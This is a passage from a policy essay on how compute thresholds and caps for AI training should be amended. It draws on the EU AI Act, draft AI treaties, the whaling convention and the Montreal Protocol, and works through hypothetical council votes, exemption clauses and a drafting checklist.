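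Because New York and Illinois use the same figure, a developer that wants a higher threshold in all three states has to persuade three legislatures, and so does a campaigner who wants a lower one. Although uniformity is convenient for developers, they might find it easier to lobby for a higher revenue figure, which gets less attention, than for a higher compute threshold.

### Voluntary limits and developers who ask for a slowdown

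A developer that sets its own limits also controls the rules for changing them. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy pledging to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In 2026, it dropped that pledge from the policy, and no outside body had to agree.

There is a reasonable case for letting a company out of such a promise, because if one developer pauses and its competitors don't, the dangerous models still appear, and the developer that took the risk most seriously has less influence over them. But competition is also the main reason to want a pledge. A promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it would hurt its business protects the public mostly when the company has little to lose.

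Yet some developers now ask for limits on the whole industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted companies to keep developing models but take enough time to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. In July more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for a mechanism to control the pace of improvement.

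Olson's theory is consistent with this. Every developer may benefit if they all slow down, but one that slows down alone may lose, so each has a reason to break its own promise and ask for a binding rule. A company can therefore sincerely want a limit on everybody while loosening its own. Stigler would suggest a less flattering motive, which is that a company near the front gains from rules that hold back its rivals.

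Amodei's proposals contain some evidence for each view. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators who could publish their findings, which could embarrass the company whether or not other developers did the same. He also asked Washington to exempt rivals from competition law so they could coordinate on safety, an exemption that companies could abuse. As Constantin points out, he didn't mention that the EU already requires much of what he described. The reported proposals don't include a lower compute threshold, so they are weak evidence that developers would accept one. Support for a specific threshold that restricted Anthropic's own next model would be much stronger evidence.

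### How to tell a justified update from a concession

A self-interested request can still be correct, so the deciding body needs to test the proposal rather than the proposer's motives. Four questions cover most of that test.

#### Capability evidence

Before raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the body needs to know what models between those figures can do. Erben and colleagues judge that previous-generation models in this range likely pose no systemic risk. They may well be right, but recent models in the range could be far more capable. The body should test both generations, and give more weight to the recent model with the weakest evidence of safety than to a good average across models.

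The threshold's purpose determines what the tests have to show. If the aim is to catch the most advanced models, the body can compare each model with the current leaders. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes doing this by combining scores from many benchmarks into a few measures of capability. If the aim is to catch dangerous models, a model could fall behind the leaders and still be dangerous, so the developer would have to show that it lacks the dangerous abilities or that society can now cope with them, for instance because defenders have used AI to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

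#### Who gains

The body should list every known model that the increase would exempt, along with its developer. If most belong to companies that campaigned for the increase, or that are based in the states that proposed it, the body should examine the evidence more closely, though the increase may still be justified. The France and Germany case would call for this scrutiny because the reported aim was to help local companies, not to correct a mistake about risk.

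#### Whether duties are replaced or removed

A higher threshold does less harm if other protections remain. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. If the threshold rose to 10^26, models that fell below it would keep those duties but lose the ones aimed at systemic risk. Instead of raising the threshold, the Commission could drop the most expensive testing for these models and keep the requirements on incident reporting and security.

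The Omnibus postponed duties without removing them. It delayed the rules for many high-risk uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. That reason was easy to verify, since the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The legislators also set fixed start dates, so a further delay in the standards doesn't automatically postpone the duties again. Developers gained time, but the change has the features of a justified update.

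#### Whether the counting rules change at the same time

Two modest changes can together exempt a model that neither would exempt alone. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, including 6 × 10^25 used to make synthetic data. If the regulator raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the model would still be covered. If the regulator instead kept the threshold at 10^25 but stopped counting synthetic data, the total would fall to 9 × 10^25 and the model would also still be covered. If the regulator did both, as the lobbying paper asks, the model would fall below the threshold.

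Independent experts can create the same problem unintentionally. When a developer combines several existing models into one, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute used to train the largest, for practicality. Under the higher threshold they also recommend, a developer could combine ten models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each and stay below the threshold, even though the training compute totaled 9 × 10^26 FLOP. They mention that developers could hide compute in roughly this way but see no evidence that the practice would become common. Even so, a regulator should calculate the joint effect of the two recommendations before adopting both.

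A drafter can turn the four questions into a condition for any increase:

A proposal to raise the threshold must state whether the threshold is meant to catch the most advanced models or all models with a given capability. It must name every known model that would be subject to fewer duties, along with its developer, and give independent test results for a sample of these models that includes the most recent. It must also list the duties that would remain and any that would replace those removed. If the counting rules have changed in the past 12 months, or a change is pending, the proposal must give the combined effect of that change and the higher threshold on each model. Members must publish their contacts with developers about the proposal at least 30 days before the vote.

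Under paragraph 2, the EU's proposed increase would require a list of about 53 models, which is manageable because developers already have to notify the Commission when a model crosses 10^25. A treaty body with a cap couldn't make such a list, because the models an increase would allow don't exist yet. It would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of models trained under special permits, and developers would supply much of the data for both.

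## How one-way rules are bypassed or backfire, and the exceptions that prevent it

A government that can't win a vote to raise a compute cap may still be able to bypass the amendment rule. Five methods are common, and most of them loosen the cap.

| Way round the rule | Effect on a cap |
|---|---|
| Repealing the rule by ordinary law | Relaxes it, often completely |
| Leaving the treaty | Relaxes it for the state that leaves, and for any rival that follows |
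| Changing what counts as training compute | Relaxes it if the counted total shrinks, tightens it if the total grows |
| Not enforcing it | Relaxes it |
| Delay | Relaxes it if a reduction is late, keeps it too tight if a review is late |

### A two-thirds rule in an ordinary statute

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 was meant to stop prime ministers from calling elections whenever the polls suited them. An early election needed the support of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, or 434 MPs, unless the government lost a confidence vote and no government won one within 14 days. In 2017 MPs easily met the two-thirds requirement, backing an early election by 522 votes to 13.

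According to the House of Commons Library, Boris Johnson's government failed on 4 September, 9 September and 28 October 2019 to win the two-thirds of all Commons seats required for an early election. PoliticsHome's *Fresh blow for Boris Johnson as MPs reject bid* gives the last result as 299 to 70. The 299 votes in favour were 81% of those cast but 135 short of the requirement.

The next day the government introduced a short bill to hold an election on 12 December. The Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* explains that such a bill needed only a simple majority, although the House of Lords also had to pass it and MPs could amend it. The government's bill passed the Commons in a day.

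The final vote was 438 to 20, according to UK Parliament's *MPs have voted for a early parliamentary general election* (2019), which was more than the 434 votes required by the rule the bill bypassed. But MPs who knew that a simple majority would pass the bill anyway had little reason to hold out, and the votes on disputed details were much closer. An attempt to move the election to 9 December failed by 315 to 295. The bill also gave the opposition an election date fixed in law, whereas the old procedure left the date to a prime minister they distrusted.

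So the two-thirds rule delayed the election by about eight weeks before Parliament bypassed it. According to an article on PoliticsHome, the rule caused that autumn's gridlock, because the Commons had voted three times for an election by a simple majority. Both main parties promised to repeal the Act, and the *Dissolution And Calling Of Parliament Act 2022* (2022) restored the old system as if the 2011 Act had never existed.

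If a supermajority rule for relaxing a compute threshold were in an ordinary statute, legislators could override it by passing another one. Congress blocked Medicare's automatic fee cuts this way. The rule may still give legislators time to reconsider, but a drafter who wants a delay of more than a few weeks has to put it in a constitution or a treaty.

### How one vote protected whaling and then the whaling ban

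Treaties are harder to repeal, and the longest test of a supermajority rule in one is the whaling convention of 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member state has one vote. Raising or lowering a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority of the members voting (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946). A government that objects within 90 days isn't bound by the change.

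In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The change needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24 of 32. Until then this rule had protected whaling, since nine opponents could have kept the old limits in place, but afterwards it made the ban hard to lift.

The whaling ban came with a promise of review. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, reproduces the clause, under which the Commission would assess whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and consider setting other limits. He also quotes supporters who told the Commission that the measure was temporary. Spain called it an interruption, and Britain had said in 1981 that it wanted a moratorium and not a permanent ban. Morishita, a Japanese official who later chaired the Commission, argues Japan's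 case throughout, but the wording of the clause supports his claim that the ban was meant to be temporary. However, the clause obliged members only to consider new limits, so the limit stayed at zero if they took no further action.

By 1992 the Commission's scientists had a formula for calculating safe catches that allowed for errors in past reports and for environmental disasters. One of them thought it so cautious that almost every fishery in the world would have to close if governments applied it to fish. The scientists recommended it unanimously, but the Commission still didn't adopt it in 1993. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired their committee, resigned, writing that the reasons for not adopting it "were nothing to do with science".

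The Commission endorsed the formula in 1994 but wanted a system of inspection before using it. This condition was reasonable, because the convention leaves each government to prosecute its own whalers and Soviet fleets had left nearly 180,000 whales out of their reports. Over more than ten years and 40 meetings, the members failed to agree on inspections. Anti-whaling states blamed the whaling states for resisting international observers and their cost. Morishita says that whenever his side accepted one condition, the other side added another. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) records that by 2007 the Commission recognised it had reached an impasse. The formula has never set a catch limit under the convention.

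Japan tried to change the voting rule in September 2018. Its package would have set catch limits for some species and let a simple majority make later changes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). The package itself needed a three-quarters majority to pass. At the same meeting, Brazil and its allies proposed a new whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which would have tightened the rules.

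| Proposal | Direction | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero catch limits, 1982 | Tighten | 25 | 7 | 24 | Passed |
| South Atlantic sanctuary, 2018 | Tighten | 39 | 25 | 48 | Failed |
| Japan's package, 2018 | Relax | 27 | 41 | 51 | Failed |

The Maritime Executive's *South Atlantic Whale Sanctuary Proposal Defeated* notes the irony that Japan voted against a sanctuary that would have passed under the simple majority rule Japan wanted. Japan's own package would have failed under either rule.

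A simple-majority rule would also have made the moratorium less stable. In 2006 members declared, by a one-vote margin, that it was no longer necessary. In 2018 they reaffirmed its importance by 40 to 27. Neither declaration was binding, and members might have voted differently if the votes had been binding.

Japan announced its withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission on 26 December 2018. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) said that it had sought sustainable commercial whaling through the Commission for over 30 years. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japan planned to start whaling in its own waters the next day. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* lists catch limits calculated in line with the Commission's own formula, which the Commission wouldn't use.

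The three-quarters vote is the same for tightening and loosening, so in practice it protects whatever limit is in force. In whaling, this has favoured the strict side since 1982 because better ships do not weaken a catch limit of zero. A fixed compute cap becomes less strict as efficiency improves, so copying the whaling vote would make it harder to pass the reductions needed to keep the cap strict.

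### How the Montreal Protocol differs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, leaves much less room for opting out. The parties can speed up or slow down the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment". An adjustment binds every party six months after official notice, without ratification, and no party can escape it by objecting. The parties must seek consensus first, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those voting, provided this includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

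The parties have mostly used adjustments to tighten the limits. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1999. An adjustment in 1990 changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

Not every adjustment has tightened the controls. The schedule for HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, left developed countries a small allowance from 2020 to 2030 for servicing old refrigerators and air conditioners. In 2018 the parties widened the permitted uses to include fire-protection equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and a treatment for burns. This relaxation was minor because the allowance stayed at 0.5% of each country's baseline.

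Relaxing takes the same vote as tightening, so the voting rule can't explain why most of the changes tightened the limits. A more likely reason is that manufacturers found substitutes sooner than expected, which made each cut cheaper than the last. Compute has no such substitute yet, except perhaps better algorithms, which make a cap easier to comply with but also weaken it.

A compute treaty could still adopt the binding adjustment, which states can't escape by objecting. Norway objected to the whaling ban and has continued to hunt. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection to the ban, and resumed whaling in 2006. If a state with large data centres could similarly object to a lower compute cap, the cap would bind only the states that accepted it.

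### Why members may refuse a restriction they can't undo

A drawback of binding everyone is that members who expect to be stuck with a restriction have a reason to vote against it. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) studies bargaining in which today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default. It finds that players disagree more often than they would if the default came from outside, and that the existing policy tends to survive even when circumstances change. Under some conditions the players never reach another agreement, which can happen even when their preferences are almost identical if they are patient enough.

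Dziuda and Loeper's main assumptions are that the players' preferences change over time, their interests don't fully coincide, and each agreement stays in force until they reach a new one.

To see why a restriction can fail although everyone wants it, suppose two states must both agree to change a cap. A worrying test result makes a lower cap worth 10 units to each of them this year. There is an even chance that the worry will prove groundless. If it does, the lower cap will cost the first state 6 units a year, but the second state will want to keep it anyway. If the first state expects to wait five years for the second to give in, its expected loss is

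0.5 × 6 × 5 = 15,

which is more than the 10 it gains now. It votes no, and the cap stays loose in a year when both states wanted it lower. If the worry proves justified, they can still lower the cap next year, so the first state gives up only this year's benefit by refusing. It would accept a lower cap that it expected to be stuck with for less than about three years and four months, or one that lapsed after a year.

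A cautious state may likewise block a harmless increase because it doubts that the others will ever agree to reverse it.

This matters only if members look well ahead. A minister who expects to leave office in two years won't worry much about being locked in for five. Short-sightedness was one of the better reasons for making a cap hard to relax, so the members who most need that protection are the least likely to be put off by it. A council of patient members is more likely to end up in gridlock, and it has less need of an asymmetric vote.

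The whaling ban fits the theory fairly well. Supporters presented it as temporary, and it passed with one vote to spare. Whaling states then saw it become permanent, which gave them good reason to refuse a new sanctuary in 2018. But they might have refused anyway because they wanted to whale there.

### American nuclear power as a case of over-tightening

Critics of strict safety rules often cite American nuclear power. Since the 1970s, its regulators have required operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the numerical limits. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argues that this standard has no stopping point, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper than its competitors, another safety measure seems reasonable, until the cost advantage is gone. Regulators also changed rules while plants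 were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Coal plants, whose air pollution kills people every year, supplied much of the electricity instead.

Regulation explains only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only some of that increase. In recent projects, workers' productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

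These causes are hard to separate. Supervisors may spend much of their time on paperwork the regulator demands, and a crew waiting for an inspector looks unproductive. On the other hand, high interest rates made slow projects very expensive, and slower growth in electricity demand after 1973 gave utilities a reason to delay or cancel plants under any rules. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found much milder cost increases in many other countries, and falling costs in some. That suggests the problem was specific to America, but it could be the regulation, the management or both.

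Regulation probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The case is still useful to a drafter because an open-ended standard allowed the rules to tighten without a series of votes, and the regulator had no matching duty to consider what the country lost when plants weren't built. In 2024, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was almost fifty years old, Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

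### Exemptions that shrink and exemptions that grow

If a cap is hard to raise, some harmless projects will need another way to exceed it. Exemptions provide one and make members more willing to accept a strict cap, but they can also replace the cap altogether.

The Montreal Protocol has two exemptions for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, and only one of them is limited in quantity and time. Developed countries had to phase out the gas by 2005, but a country whose farmers had no workable alternative could ask for a critical-use exemption. A technical panel reviewed each request, and the parties then approved a tonnage for a particular crop and year. The exempted amount for the United States fell from more than a third of its baseline in 2005 to about 1% by 2016. The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipping. That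 exemption has no limit on quantity and no expiry date, and it now accounts for most of the remaining legal use.

Whaling rules have an even looser exemption, which lets any government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research, set the number itself and decide what happens to the proceeds. In 2010, Japan's quota for its Antarctic research programme was 935 whales. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme's scientific aims didn't justify the numbers taken, but Japan announced a new Antarctic programme the following year.

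The most important questions seem to be whether someone other than the applicant grants the exemption, whether the total is capped, and whether the exemption expires.

#### Time-limited exemptions

Suppose that raising a cap takes ten votes in a council of 15, but exempting a training run takes only eight. Eight states that each want a larger model can vote for one another's requests, and all eight will get one. Nobody has raised the cap, yet a majority of the council is training above it. A safer clause might read:

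> 1. The Council may exempt a named training run from the cap for up to 12 months, by the same vote required to raise the cap.
> 2. All exempted runs in a year may together use no more than five times the cap.
> 3. An applicant must show, when applying and at each renewal, that no model within the cap could serve the same purpose.
> 4. Inspectors hold the model's weights. When the exemption ends, the developer must stop using the model, and nobody may train another model on its output.

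With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, paragraph 2 allows one run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP or two of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This limit is tied to the cap and falls with it, so more applicants can't raise it. Paragraph 4 is necessary because a model, unlike methyl bromide, can be used again.

#### Carve-outs for narrow systems

Some models need a lot of compute but have few of the abilities that worry the cap's supporters. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, used about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the cap in the MIRI draft. A successor to ESM3 would probably need the draft's exemption for purposes such as medicine.

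A model's stated purpose is a poor test for an exception, because a developer could describe a general model as a medical one, and a model that designs proteins might help somebody design a toxin. A drafter can do better by defining the exception by what goes into the model and what comes out. For example, a training run might qualify if its data contain only protein sequences and structures, with no ordinary text or computer code, and if biosecurity experts have cleared it. Inspectors can check the data before the run starts. An exception for "software engineering" would cover much of what the leading general models do, even though the term sounds narrow.

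The MIRI draft's broadest exemption is for existing models. Scher and colleagues want to stop new training above 10^24 FLOP while preserving access to current AI that is safe, so people could keep using models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The exemption is sensible because it prevents a sudden loss of access and no new model can qualify. But it also encourages developers to finish large runs before the deadline, so the cut-off should be a date before negotiations become public.

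#### Rebuttal for individual models

Article 52 of the EU AI Act already lets a developer argue, with evidence, that a particular model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. This exception suits a reporting threshold but not a cap, because a developer barred from training a model has no model to test. The nearest equivalent under a cap is a request to train an existing model further, since evaluators can at least examine the model as it stands.

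Rebuttals can loosen a threshold gradually if each decision becomes a precedent. Suppose a regulator exempts one model and then accepts any model that scores no more than 20% higher than the last one exempted. After four steps, it could be exempting models that score about twice as high as the first, although no single decision looked unreasonable. The regulator should instead compare every applicant's model with one fixed reference model and publish the comparison.

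### What a state must do before it leaves

No exemption will satisfy every state, so a treaty also needs terms for leaving. The whaling convention makes leaving easy, because a member that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June, and other members can leave on the same date if they give their own notice within a month.

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has much stricter withdrawal rules. A state may leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still take "Protective Actions" against it.

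The reason for such severity is that one departure can do far more damage to an AI treaty than to a whaling one. Most of the world's whales kept their protection after Japan left, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if both countries stopped, some other developer would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years unless the treaty bound it too. A state that saw a rival leave would face great pressure to follow. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles was supposed to last indefinitely, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

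A state probably wouldn't use the draft's withdrawal procedure. A government that leaves in order to train larger models needs its chips, so it gains almost nothing by leaving lawfully without them and would do better to keep them and break the treaty openly. The terms are therefore useful mainly because they establish in advance that keeping the chips is a violation, which makes it easier for the other members to respond together.

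Strict terms may also keep states from joining. By Dziuda and Loeper's logic, a government that can't leave without surrendering its computing industry will be far more careful about what it signs, and may insist on a veto over every later reduction. To make the terms less forbidding, the treaty could require that the chips be stored under joint guard during the notice year instead of destroyed, and returned if the state decides to stay. The treaty should also bar a state from leaving and then rejoining with an objection to the cap, as Iceland did with the whaling ban.

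## Five amendment rules applied to the same threshold

An invented case makes it possible to compare whole amendment rules. A council of 15 members considers the same proposals and casts the same votes under each of five rules:

1. Simple majority: eight members can lower or raise the cap.
2. Consensus: any change needs all 15.
3. Ratchet: eight members can lower the cap, and nobody can raise it.
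4. Two-thirds to raise: eight members can lower the cap, but raising it takes ten.
5. Schedule: the cap falls threefold every year unless ten members vote to halt the fall or raise the cap.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September 2025 treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also has a 15-member council, and its rule is close to simple majority. Scher and colleagues chose consensus for their November agreement, but between two countries instead of 15.

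The cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is strict compared with other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. A higher starting point would multiply every figure below by the same factor. It would also let a schedule run longer, since a cap that falls threefold a year takes 10.5 years to get from 10^27 to 10^22, compared with 4.2 years from 10^24.

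Efficiency improves threefold in each of the first two years and 1.5-fold in each of the next two. Such a slowdown is plausible once a cap stops training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates by extrapolation that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs.

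The council votes on four proposals.

| Year | Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut the cap threefold | 9 |
| 2 | Cut the cap threefold | 9 |
| 2 | Raise the cap tenfold, as developers want | 8 |
| 4 | Raise the cap twofold, on the strength of new evidence | 11 |

Each year, the efficiency gain comes first, then the vote on a cut, then the vote on a raise. Each proposal multiplies the cap in force at that moment. Under the schedule, the nine members who want a cut don't propose one, because the cut they want is already due. A successful raise replaces that year's scheduled cut.

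The votes in year 2 add up to 17, so at least two members back both the cut and the raise. They might have made a deal, or developers might have lobbied them between the two votes.

The last column of the next table is the cap multiplied by the cumulative efficiency gain, which is 3, 9, 13.5 and 20.25 at the end of years 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Rule | Year | What passes | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute permitted (FLOP) |
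|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | Cut | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| | 2 | Cut and raise | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| | 3 | No proposals | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| | 4 | Raise | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Consensus | 1 | Nothing | 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| | 2 | Nothing | 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| | 3 | No proposals | 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| | 4 | Nothing | 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
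| Ratchet | 1 | Cut | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| | 2 | Cut | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| | 3 | No proposals | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| | 4 | Nothing | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Two-thirds to raise | 1 | Cut | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| | 2 | Cut | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| | 3 | No proposals | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| | 4 | Raise | 2.2 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Schedule | 1 | Scheduled cut | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
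| | 2 | Scheduled cut | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| | 3 | Scheduled cut | 3.7 × 10^22 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| | 4 | Raise, replacing the cut | 7.4 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

### Why the results differ

If the council aims to hold capability at its original level, the last column should stay at 10^24. Simple majority ends furthest from that target, at 45 times the intended level. Even leaving the cap alone does better, permitting about 2.0 × 10^25 after four years. Under simple majority, nine members cut the cap ninefold over two years, but a single vote by eight members then more than reverses those cuts.

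Consensus produces the same result as leaving the cap alone. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* quotes a standard account that requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach but means fewer states can be outvoted. That account fits a council whose failed votes leave things as they were. Here the cap loosens when a vote to cut it fails, so the six members who opposed the cuts got a looser cap without having to propose one.

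The ratchet and the two-thirds rule differ only in year 4, when the ratchet blocks a doubling of the cap that eleven members support. Nobody proposed a cut in years 3 and 4, so efficiency gains had already raised the effective compute allowed under the cap to 2.25 times the original level. The ratchet keeps it at that level, while the two-thirds rule raises it to 4.5 times the original, more than the eleven members intended. If the new evidence showed that twice the original effective compute was safe, the existing cap already allowed slightly more than that.

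The schedule comes closest, at 1.5 times the original level, but partly by luck. Its threefold cuts are too steep once efficiency gains slow to 1.5-fold, and in year 3 it permits only half of what the council intended. Without the year-4 raise, the cap would have been about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and permitted about 2.5 × 10^23, a quarter of the intended level. If the raise had followed that year's scheduled cut instead of replacing it, the cap would have permitted half the intended level.

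The order of the votes also matters more than the table suggests, because members usually propose a specific number rather than a multiple of the cap in force. Suppose that under simple majority, with the cap at 3.3 × 10^23 at the start of year 2, one side proposes 1.1 × 10^23, the other proposes 3.3 × 10^24, and both pass. The second replaces the first, so the final cap differs by a factor of 30 depending on the order. If the proposals were instead a threefold cut and a tenfold raise, each multiplying the cap in force, the final cap would be the same in either order.

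Under Rule 81 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, members can't reconsider an adopted or rejected proposal in the same session unless two-thirds of those present and voting agree. If the council borrowed that rule, and its chair treated the second number as a reconsideration of the first, the first vote would decide instead, because neither side has the ten votes needed to reopen the question. With or without this rule, whoever sets the agenda determines the cap.

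### Changing one input at a time

The next table gives the effective compute permitted after four years, as a multiple of the original 10^24 FLOP. Each column after the first changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Rule | Original inputs | Three-quarters instead of two-thirds | Sixfold gain every year | No efficiency gain | Two more votes for the year-2 raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
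| Simple majority | 45 | 45 | 2,880 | 2.2 | 45 |
| Consensus | 20 | 20 | 1,300 | 1 | 20 |
| Ratchet | 2.25 | 2.25 | 144 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| Two-thirds to raise | 4.5 | 2.25 | 288 | 0.22 | 45 |
| Schedule | 1.5 | 0.25 | 96 | 0.07 | 45 |

Three-quarters of 15 is 11.25, so a raise needs 12 votes, and the 11 supporters in year 4 are one short. This affects the schedule most, reducing its result to a sixth of what it was, because the raise fails and the scheduled cut also goes ahead. The two-thirds rule in effect becomes a ratchet.

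A sixfold gain is at the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it isn't an extreme assumption. Ho and colleagues estimated the annual gain directly from individual models and got factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, though they consider that method quite unreliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that automating AI research could push the annual gain above its historical average of about threefold.

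With a sixfold gain, every result rises by the same factor of 64 because none of the five rules responds to the measured gain. The result under simple majority rises most in absolute terms. The schedule still comes closest to the original level, but it permits 96 times too much. Correcting the schedule each year would have limited benefit because the cap would reach 10^22 FLOP, roughly the lowest level inspectors could enforce, during the third year.

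With no efficiency gain, the ranking nearly reverses. Consensus leaves the cap at exactly the intended level, because the original cap never needed to change. The ratchet leaves it at a ninth of that level, and no vote can restore it. The November agreement's research limits are meant to prevent efficiency gains and so produce this case. The assumption of fixed votes is least realistic here, though, since members who saw no gain would have less reason to back the cuts.

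Lobbying raises the final cap most under the schedule. With ten votes, the developers' tenfold raise passes in year 2 and cancels that year's threefold cut, so the final cap is 30 times higher than it would be without lobbying. Under the two-thirds rule it is ten times higher, and under simple majority it doesn't change because the raise had already passed without lobbying. All three rules end at the same cap, 45 times the original level. The cap would rise much less under the schedule if ten members could halt the schedule but not raise the cap. Halts in years 2 and 4 would leave it at 2.25 times the original level.

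Consensus and the ratchet would still block the tenfold raise with ten votes in favour, but a developer facing a ratchet would lobby against the cuts instead. The cuts passed with one vote to spare, so if two of the nine supporters had changed sides before the first vote, both cuts would have failed, and the ratchet would have permitted 20 times the original level. The same two members might oppose the cuts even without lobbying, because they could never undo them. The schedule avoids this weakness because its cuts don't need a vote.

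### A checklist for reviewing a draft clause

A drafter looking for existing wording can start with Bélanger and Morin's *Treaty amendment procedures*, which surveys 491 amendment procedures across 691 environmental agreements and sorts them into types. The questions below are based on the failures shown in the two tables.

1. What happens to the cap if every vote fails? Under consensus it stayed at 10^24 FLOP and became 20 times too loose. The clauses on individual training runs need the same check. In the September treaty, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. The November agreement requires written approval for such a run.

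2. How often must the council consider a change? Nobody proposed one in year 3, and effective compute rose by half under every rule except the schedule. MIRI's November agreement and the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site both provide for a review conference every three years. By the first one, an unchanged cap in this case would permit 13.5 times as much as intended.

3. Can a narrow majority reverse several cuts at once? Under simple majority, eight members did. A limit of twofold on any single increase would have reduced the final result from 45 times the original level to 9, without changing the number of votes required.

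4. Does the required share apply to all members or only to those who vote? Eight votes are two-thirds of 12, so if three opponents abstained, the developers' raise could pass under a two-thirds rule without a single convert. A legal opinion published with the UN General Assembly's rules draws this distinction. Most decisions need a majority of those present and voting, but arranging to meet away from headquarters when the Assembly isn't in session takes a majority of the entire membership. With the 150 members of that time, that meant 76 votes, however many took part.

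5. Do proposals multiply the cap or replace it, and which vote comes first? In year 2, the answers could change the cap 30-fold.

6. Does a vote to raise the cap replace the scheduled cut or follow it? In year 4, this made the difference between 1.5 times the original level and half of it.

7. Does halting the schedule take the same vote as raising the cap? When it did, two converts were enough to loosen the result 30-fold.

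8. Does the schedule adjust to measured efficiency gains? A fixed factor of three was too strict when gains slowed and far too loose when they reached sixfold.

9. Does a request for an increase give the effective compute it would permit? In year 4, the council approved a doubling without counting the 2.25-fold loosening that had already happened.

10. Can the council correct a cap that is too strict? With no efficiency gain, the ratchet left the cap nine times too low for good.

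11. Can inspectors enforce the lowest cap the rule could produce? On Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 unmonitored H100 chips would reach the schedule's final cap in 54 days.

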